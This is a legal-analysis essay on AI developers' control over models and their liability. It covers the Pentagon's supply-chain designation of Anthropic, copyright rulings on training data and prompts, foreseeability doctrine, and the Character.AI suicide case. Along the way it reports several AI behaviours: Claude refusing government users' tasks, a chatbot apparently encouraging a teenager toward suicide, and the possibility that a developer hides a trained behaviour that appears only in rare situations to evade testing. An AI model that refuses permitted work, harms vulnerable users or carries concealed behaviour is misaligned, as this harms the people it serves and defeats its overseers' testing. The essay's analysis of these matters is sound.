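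The military usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system identifies a target and launches a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace these restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

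On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The formal determination is dated 3 March.

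Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they are separate sources of authority. Each has its own definition of supply-chain risk and its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Legislation prompted by a 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
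| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" how the system works | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" how the product works |
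| Who reviews it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes also require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### San Francisco: no access after delivery

Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on almost all its claims on 27 August 2026. Courts reviewing a government decision look mostly at the administrative record, the documents on which officials based the decision. In this case, the reasoning was essentially contained in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be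 operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could do this to a model that the military was already running. Anthropic submitted a declaration by its head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the government offered no evidence against it. Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the military types. A deployed model also does not change on its own, so drift of the kind Michael described would require someone to replace the model.

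To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, rather than send a small fix as a software company would. Before a new model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

As this evidence came in, the government shifted its argument from Anthropic's control over Claude in operation to its control over the design of future versions. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. In later briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the government's "true concern" and that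 the government feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

Lin counted these changes as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. They look bad for the government, because if Anthropic had been able to shut down Claude during a battle, that would have been the government's best argument. However, the later argument isn't weak just because it came later. Anthropic does train every new version, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of weights.

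Lin gave two main answers to this argument. First, the danger is not specific to Anthropic. Many suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company, and officials had tied this distrust to Anthropic's public criticism. Second, the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model and tests it first. The government did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change.

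The second answer is somewhat optimistic as a technical matter. Testers see only a sample of what a model might do, and a developer that wanted to hide a behaviour could train the model to show it only in rare situations. But the government had to support this argument with evidence, and Lin found none in the record.

Lin gave the contract even less weight as a form of control. The limits on military use were "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the military used the model. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He turned out to mean an offer, made in a December 2025 meeting, that the Pentagon could call Anthropic to ask for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Lin held that section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's openly stated terms. The Pentagon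 could buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The government asked for the greatest possible deference, arguing that predicting supply-chain risk is the military's expertise. Lin accepted that courts owe it deference on national security but found that "even according maximum deference" the facts did not meet the definition, because officials had given no concrete reason to suspect secret sabotage. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had not seriously considered less intrusive measures. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude.

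The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction of 26 March, which blocked the same measures while the case went on. The parties agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

### Washington: restrictions built into the model

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. In a two-to-one decision written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems was a risk under section 4713.

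Katsas began with control by design. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles for the model to follow, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The opinion treats the company's account of its alignment work as an admission that it decides what Claude will and won't do. This could affect how much developers want to invest in such work.

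Two kinds of evidence connected this training to the military. First, built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon cited refusals to its own staff and to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency. Second, a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

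Anthropic said that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military can keep running an old version without interference from Anthropic, but that version will become increasingly outdated. If the military wants a current model, it has to accept whatever Anthropic has trained into that model. On this reasoning, a developer that can't alter a model already in use still has control over customers as long as they depend on its next release.

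Anthropic also argued that the statute covers only people with bad intentions. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. The majority thought that Anthropic probably means well, but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

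The wording gives the majority some support. The 2018 statute refers to "any person" where the older one refers to "an adversary", and to "manipulate" where the older one uses "subvert". The word "maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function, so one could argue that Congress chose not to require malice for the other acts. But the majority's definition covers nearly everything an AI developer does. Any company that trains its model to refuse some requests is skilfully arranging the product to decline them. If that is enough, almost every developer meets the definition, and the real limits must come from the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work.

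The majority applied those requirements leniently. It held that assessments of national security call for "more deference", and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The same three judges had been similarly cautious on 8 April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they were reluctant to supervise how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

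The judges' remarks in May suggest that they were also worried about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". These remarks are in tension with an opinion about how thoroughly Anthropic controls Claude. Both can be true, since training doesn't determine every answer, and a commander whose software refuses an order may not care whether anybody intended the refusal. But every large model is unpredictable, and an accidental failure is hard to describe as a person manipulating a product, even under the majority's broad definition.

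The best argument for the result is practical. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Any army would want to know that its equipment will work, and a supplier with strong views about proper use is a less certain source than one without them. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for a designation, which also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

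### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and argued in her dissent that Anthropic falls outside the definition. The Clearinghouse's case summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" it, but the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from the dissent contradict this.

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. The statute lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". She concluded that "manipulate" must likewise refer to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the legislative history supported this reading because it showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that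 the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words describe a different threat.

Her objection to the consequences is harder to answer than her reading of the text. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on how its product functions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the Pentagon considers those restrictions unreasonable. Any company that replaces Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation. She thought the law did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

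The majority could reply that it did not say every restriction justifies exclusion, since the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary. But if a court defers to the Secretary on necessity and alternatives, and also reads the definition broadly, the Secretary faces few limits in practice.

### How far the two rulings disagree

The two courts don't disagree about whether Anthropic can intervene in a running copy of Claude. Lin found it undisputed that it can't, and the majority in Washington responded by discussing new versions, so it didn't need to find that a kill switch exists. Both courts also accept that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. A judge in a later case who wants to know how such a model works would find the two rulings broadly compatible.

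Lin and the D.C. Circuit faced different legal questions, which explains much of the difference in their results. Lin had to decide whether an adversary might secretly subvert a military system, which does not describe a developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks and tells the customer. The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether any person might manipulate a product to deny some of its functions, and it read that definition to cover the same training. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Lin might therefore have upheld a designation under section 4713 if the majority's reading had bound her, though her findings about speech and procedure would still have been obstacles.

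The two courts disagree more clearly about what certain events show, such as the refusals at the CDC in 2025. According to Lin, the model refused some prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing suggested that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome. Lin saw a customer using the wrong version, while the D.C. Circuit took refusals like these as evidence that restrictions inside Claude do stop government work. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, since the episode shows that design control affects government users and that the developer was willing to change those effects when asked.

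The dispute over the military operation is similar. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion connects the episode to the operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic put in the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the executive took no action, and that no one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the uncertainty the exchange had caused. A military customer could reasonably feel uncertain after such a conversation, but Amodei's assurance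 should have removed some of that uncertainty, and the operation gave no example of Claude failing to work.

The courts contradict each other on why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason and that officials wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, and that the company's support for AI regulation had nothing to do with it. Lin was also reviewing the President's order and Hegseth's social-media post, which included remarks about arrogance and a "woke company", so she had stronger evidence of motive. But both courts reviewed determinations made on the same day and supported by the same memo, and the difference in statutes can't explain their opposite findings about motive.

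In one document from Lin's case, the government told her it feared Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If she was right, the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation, which is a problem for the D.C. Circuit's version. The government might answer that the refusal was evidence of what Anthropic would like its models to do, and so made a secret change more likely. But a company planning such a change would have had good reason to sign the contract first.

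The judges also differed on whether to consider the kinds of control together. The usage terms had no technical effect on Claude Gov and by themselves gave Anthropic little power over the military, but they showed which tasks Anthropic wanted to prevent. The D.C. Circuit majority considered that knowledge alongside Anthropic's power over training and saw the combination as a risk. Lin considered them separately and found the contract harmless and the power over training no different from any other supplier's.

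Neither ruling is final. The Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit rejected both petitions. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, before the full court instead of a panel of three. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The Clearinghouse listed the appeal as ongoing in November, and the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

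### Outputs that come from the training data

In the Claude cases, no output had harmed anyone. Two European courts dealt with that situation in November 2025. Because of control by design, both rejected the developers' argument that the user who writes the prompt, not the company that trains the model, is responsible for the output.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London, complaining that Stability had used its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Before the end of the trial, Getty abandoned its claims that the training and the resulting images infringed copyright. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not store or reproduce them.

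Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with recognisable, often garbled versions of the watermarks used by Getty and its iStock brand. Stability argued that users were responsible for these images because they wrote the prompts, but Smith disagreed. The watermarks appeared because the training images had contained them, and the developer controls what goes into the training data. A user who asks for a picture of a football match doesn't choose the training data and presumably doesn't want a watermark.

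She based responsibility on a precaution that only the developer could have taken, removing watermarked pictures before training. But she found infringement only in a few examples from older versions, and did not find that it had been widespread. She also did not decide who is responsible when a model produces a copy of a photograph, because Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

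A week after the London ruling, on 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I decided *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued because ChatGPT would reproduce large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when users simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for outputs because their prompts produce them.

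The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. It reasoned that the outputs matched the originals too closely for coincidence, so the models must have memorised the texts in their weights, which the court considered a form of copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and trained the models, while users had typed only simple requests that did not determine the wording. Six months later, the same court used similar reasoning to hold Google responsible for its AI Overviews. The GEMA judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI could appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

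Smith found that Stable Diffusion contains no copies of the photographs, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models do contain the lyrics. This difference may partly reflect the evidence, since GEMA could show the models reproducing long passages almost word for word. But it does not affect responsibility for outputs, because both courts relied on the developer's choice of training data, which matters whether the model stores a text or only learns to imitate a watermark.

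This reasoning would be harder to apply to the shop's chatbot. A watermark or a lyric shows where it came from, but advice to mix bleach with ammonia probably has no single source, so the customer would have trouble pointing to a text that the developer should have left out. The customer would have to rely on the rest of the design, such as the training that should have taught the model to warn people about toxic gas. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT itself, so it controlled the model's operation as well as its design, and the Munich judgment does not cover a developer that has handed its model to someone else. The judgment also leaves open what happens when a user writes a long and detailed prompt, because the judges put weight on how little the users had contributed.

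## Control by the user: what copyright rulings say about prompts

Stability AI and OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that the person who writes a prompt is responsible for the output. Some users make a similar argument because they want to claim copyright in the output. Copyright protects only the expression of an idea, meaning the particular words, lines and colours, and not the idea itself. Someone who asks a model for a picture of an elephant at sunset has supplied an idea. To hold copyright in the picture, they must also have determined its expression, so copyright officials and judges have had to work out how much of an output a prompt controls.

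### Why the US Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The fullest official analysis is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control for authorship of the output. The Office registers copyrights, but courts don't have to follow its guidance.

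The Office relied on cases about commissioned work. In one, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed directions, but that did not make the charity an author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to redraw a set of maps, and the man was the author because the printer only had to transcribe his instructions. The Office thinks an image model is much more like the sculptor than the printer.

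The Office tested this by giving Google's Gemini a long prompt, full of photographic terms, for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed woodwork that the prompt requested. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the software filled those in, and it also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

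The same prompt produced both cat pictures, so it can't have determined the features that differ. Such variation is evidence that the user lacks control, but a user can also lack control when the picture doesn't vary. Some systems let users fix the "seed", a number that starts the random part of the process, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. A user who does this can repeat the picture but still hasn't decided what breed the cat is. The Office therefore considers how much control the person had, not whether they could predict the result. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself.

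The Office also thinks that revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't help a user claim authorship, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and copyright doesn't reward effort. An association of Christian publishers had compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it looks right. The law professor Daniel Gervais instead compared the user to a customer who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, which doesn't make the customer its author. Gervais's comparison works well for a user who accepts an output they happen to like. It works less well for one who keeps revising, because the paintings in a gallery don't change in response to a customer's requests.

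Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a prompt should count if it is detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's original conception. The Office accepts that this could happen if systems one day carry out instructions almost mechanically. For now, it recognises several other kinds of human input.

| What the person does | What copyright can cover | Example |
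|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts only | The text of the prompt, if creative enough, but not the output | The cat in glasses |
| Uploads their own work | The parts of that work still visible in the output | A drawing of a mask and roses that the artist Kris Kashtanova had software render realistically |
| Selects and arranges outputs | The selection and arrangement, but not each output | The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which combined human text with Midjourney images |
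| Edits an output | The edits, if creative enough | Redrawing chosen parts of a picture |
| Uses AI as an aid | The person's whole work | Removing a crowd from a film scene |

Some editing tools also run on prompts. Midjourney, an image generator, lets a user select one region of a picture and describe what should replace it, and the Office thinks that such edits can amount to authorship. A few of these edits could establish authorship where six hundred prompts for the whole picture fail, because each edit leaves the rest of the picture alone and the user's decisions add up. A new prompt for the whole picture can undo everything the user liked.

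### Thaler and Allen

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image that he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", naming his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided on 18 March 2025, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, summarises the court's reasoning that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, because copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow or children.

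The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* gives little guidance on prompts. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had created the machine, but the court held that he had waived this argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) notes that the court left open how much human involvement is enough. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out that the court also didn't decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026), which ended the case but did not endorse the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

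*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal district court in Colorado, tests prompting more directly. In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time. He eventually chose one, generated variations of it, picked his favourite, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

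Allen's application to register the picture did not mention AI, but the Office found out after the picture attracted national press coverage. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office issued its final refusal in September 2023. When he sued a year later, he said the lack of registration had led to infringement that "crushed" his ability to make money from the picture, according to IPWatchdog's *Author of AI-Generated Work Rejected by Copyright Office Says Lack of Protection* (2024).

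Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and argues that artists may adopt lucky accidents as their own. He cites a 1951 ruling in which the judges suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could copyright the resulting slip. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the slip is at least the engraver's own, whereas Midjourney generated Allen's entire image. The Office accepts that randomness doesn't rule out copyright, but treats it as a sign of how much the software contributed. The record includes a Midjourney prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which produced four quite different rabbits, several with high ears and one with an ear missing.

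The government also argues that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. Even if they didn't, Allen could see what each wording produced and adjust the next. His selections still account for very little of the picture, since choosing one of about 2,500 images conveys roughly as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions. The wording of the prompts must have contributed more, but Allen wouldn't disclose them to the Office because he thought it would be like explaining a magic trick.

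Allen asked for summary judgment in August 2025, and the government did so in January 2026. At the end of August 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project's page on the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, listed these filings but no ruling.

The ruling may not settle the whole dispute. The judge will interpret the Copyright Act independently but defer to the Office's factual findings, and will consider only the evidence the Office had. The government could also win just because Allen refused to disclaim the Midjourney image. The government's brief excludes from its argument newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Even if Allen loses, someone who makes 624 successive edits to a single picture could still have a good claim.

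### Li v. Liu and later Chinese decisions

The Beijing Internet Court was more generous to a user in *Li v. Liu*, decided on 27 November 2023. Li had made a picture with Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for using it without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's report, the court agreed that only humans can be authors. But it held that Li was the author, because choosing more than 150 prompts and making later adjustments was an intellectual achievement that reflected Li's personal expression. Those prompts appear to be individual words and phrases rather than separate attempts, so the number isn't comparable to Allen's 624.

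The Beijing judges treated choosing and adjusting prompts as making aesthetic decisions, whereas the Office treats it as supplying ideas to a machine that makes those decisions. Japan's official guidelines are closer to the Chinese approach, since they list the content of the prompts and the number of attempts among the relevant factors.

A Stable Diffusion user who changes one phrase while keeping the seed and other settings fixed will often get a modified version of the same picture. The user's decisions can then add up, much as they do when someone edits an image one region at a time. The Office's report mentions seeds but treats every revised prompt as a new roll of the dice, which seems too sweeping for someone who works this way.

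*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, and later claimants have found it harder to win. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not reproduce them or supply original records showing what she had contributed. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant, because the claimant had no records from the time and offered only a later reconstruction. Both decisions became public in 2025. They are compatible with *Li v. Liu*, since a court can accept that prompting may amount to authorship and still require proof of what the user did. Failure to reproduce a picture is weak evidence by itself, though, because reproduction can depend on whether the user kept the seed, regardless of whether they made careful choices.

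### Owning an output and answering for it

The copyright rulings may seem to conflict with the liability rulings. An output can be too unpredictable for the user to count as its author, but a company may still have to pay for harm the output causes.

Part of the answer is that the user and the developer are different people. If the user's prompt didn't determine the output, it is harder for the developer to blame the user for it, as OpenAI tried to do in the GEMA case.

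No engineer at Google decided to give the cat a human hand either, so on the Office's reasoning, nobody is the author of that picture. A developer can still be liable for an output that nobody wrote, because liability for carelessness depends on control over risk, not the control over particular expression that authorship requires. Suppose the developer of the hardware shop's chatbot could use better training to reduce dangerous cleaning advice from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Over a million answers, that would mean about 10 dangerous ones instead of 1,000. The developer could therefore control how many dangerous answers the chatbot gave without choosing the wording of any of them.

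A company therefore can't use a copyright refusal to show that a harm was unforeseeable. A defendant may want to cite passages such as the U.S. Copyright Office's remark in its report that even expert researchers have limited ability to predict what specific models will do, but foreseeability in law concerns only the general kind of harm. Developers often know their models' typical mistakes. For example, the Office quotes Midjourney's documentation, which warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

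The two positions are harder to reconcile when liability depends on whose statement an output is. Munich Regional Court I held that Google's AI Overviews were Google's own content, although it also said that the disputed remark expressed nobody's conviction. Under copyright law, Google would not become the author of a text just by approving it. But someone who reads an anonymous letter aloud at a meeting may have to answer for accusations they didn't write. It makes sense for the law to be stricter about authorship, because copyright lets its owner stop other people from using a work, while attributing a statement to someone protects the people it has harmed.

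English law has an ownership rule that is closer to the liability approach. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, whoever made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work counts as its author if the work has no human author. This rewards control over the process and doesn't require anyone to have determined the particular expression. When the UK Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule in 2022, it found no case law applying it to AI.

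Users can also be liable for outputs they don't own. Prompts control ideas fairly well, and the harm in an output often comes from the idea. Someone who asks for a realistic picture of a neighbour taking a bribe has chosen the defamatory part, even if the software determines the lighting and the pose. Copyright law doesn't protect that choice because it is an idea, but a court hearing the neighbour's claim would take it into account. A user who claims authorship, as Li did, takes a further risk. If they persuade one court that they controlled the details of a picture, they would have trouble convincing another that the model was responsible for copying someone's photograph.

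## Foreseeability: what exactly must be expected

A company that could have made its model safer may still argue that nobody could have expected the harm. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but every event belongs to many kinds, some broad and some narrow. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) predicts that people injured by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will point to a particular chain of events that seems remote or novel. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the side whose description the court adopts will usually win on foreseeability.

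### The oil fire and the paraffin lamp

Judges were choosing between such descriptions long before AI. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, asked whether the oil was dangerous and, once reassured, let the men resume. About two days later, molten metal fell onto floating cotton waste and set it alight. The oil then caught fire and badly damaged the wharf.

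The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the spilled oil would burn on water. The operator could have expected the oil to foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. In 1961 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make the operator liable for the fire, because fire was a different kind of damage. If the judges had described the foreseeable harm as "damage to the wharf from spilled oil", the wharf's owners would have won.

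The Privy Council considered the same fire again in 1966, when the owners of two damaged ships sued, and this time held the operator liable. On different evidence, the judges concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and that no reasonable person would have ignored that risk when stopping the leak cost nothing. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue this in the first case, because if the fire was foreseeable, their own welding was careless, which would have defeated their claim at the time. Whether a court finds harm foreseeable therefore depends partly on what the claimant can prove, or wants to prove, about the defendant's expertise.

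In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords was less strict about whether the way an accident happens must be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning the younger boy, who was eight. The judges held that it was enough that anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

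The English Court of Appeal then decided *Doughty v Turner* (1964) the other way. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. People at the factory could have foreseen a splash, but the heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. Both claimants suffered burns from a hot substance that everyone knew was dangerous, so it is hard to see why the unexpected chemistry mattered only in *Doughty*.

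Courts can limit this arbitrariness by tying the description of the harm to the reason the conduct was careless. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) cites an American formulation under which a jury can find the required link between conduct and injury if the injury was among the risks that made the conduct negligent. For example, leaving paraffin lamps within children's reach is careless because children may burn themselves, as a child did in *Hughes*. Courts still have to choose a description, but this approach favours those from which the defendant could have worked out what to do.

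### One death at three levels of description

Suppose a teenager kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer. A court could describe the harm in at least three ways.

| Description of the harm | What the developer would have had to expect | Likely result on foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| This sentence to this user | The words that the model generated for this teenager on this evening | The developer always wins |
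| Encouragement of self-harm | That the model sometimes encourages suicidal users, or fails to discourage them | It depends on what tests, complaints and research had revealed |
| Some harm to vulnerable users | That a few fragile people among millions of users will come to harm | The developer nearly always loses |

The narrowest description of what must be foreseen is that a model would say a particular sentence to a particular boy. This fits the way engineers talk about language models, but it makes foreseeability impossible to prove. It also doesn't correspond to any precaution, since nobody trains a model to avoid something that specific.

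The broadest description, that some vulnerable person will come to harm, is true of any product with enough users, including a bicycle or a library, so it gives the developer little idea of what to change. A developer that loses on foreseeability can still win the case. OpenAI, for example, won the Georgia defamation suit *Walters v. OpenAI* even though it was well known that ChatGPT could make false statements.

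The middle description seems the most useful because specific precautions follow from it, such as training the model to respond well to suicidal remarks and testing whether it still does so after hundreds of messages. But a developer could dispute whether it fits the facts. In the Florida case of Sewell Setzer, the last messages didn't mention suicide. Sewell wrote that he could come home right now, and the chatbot, playing a character he loved, asked him to. The developer could argue that this did not encourage self-harm. His mother could argue that the real danger was a child's emotional dependence on software that pretended to love him. That description is also fairly specific, but it calls for different precautions.

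### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on Garcia's duty-of-care claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order she signed on 20 May. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she made no findings about what happened.

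According to the complaint, Sewell started using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was then rated suitable for children of 12. Its characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months, and later withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it a few days later, exchanged the last messages with the character and killed himself.

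The complaint also describes what the defendants knew. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational language model. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The two men left that year and founded Character Technologies.

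Garcia's first argument for a duty of care failed. In Florida, people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken them into custody, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son and relied instead on the developer's control over its app. Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for treating that control as equivalent to custody.

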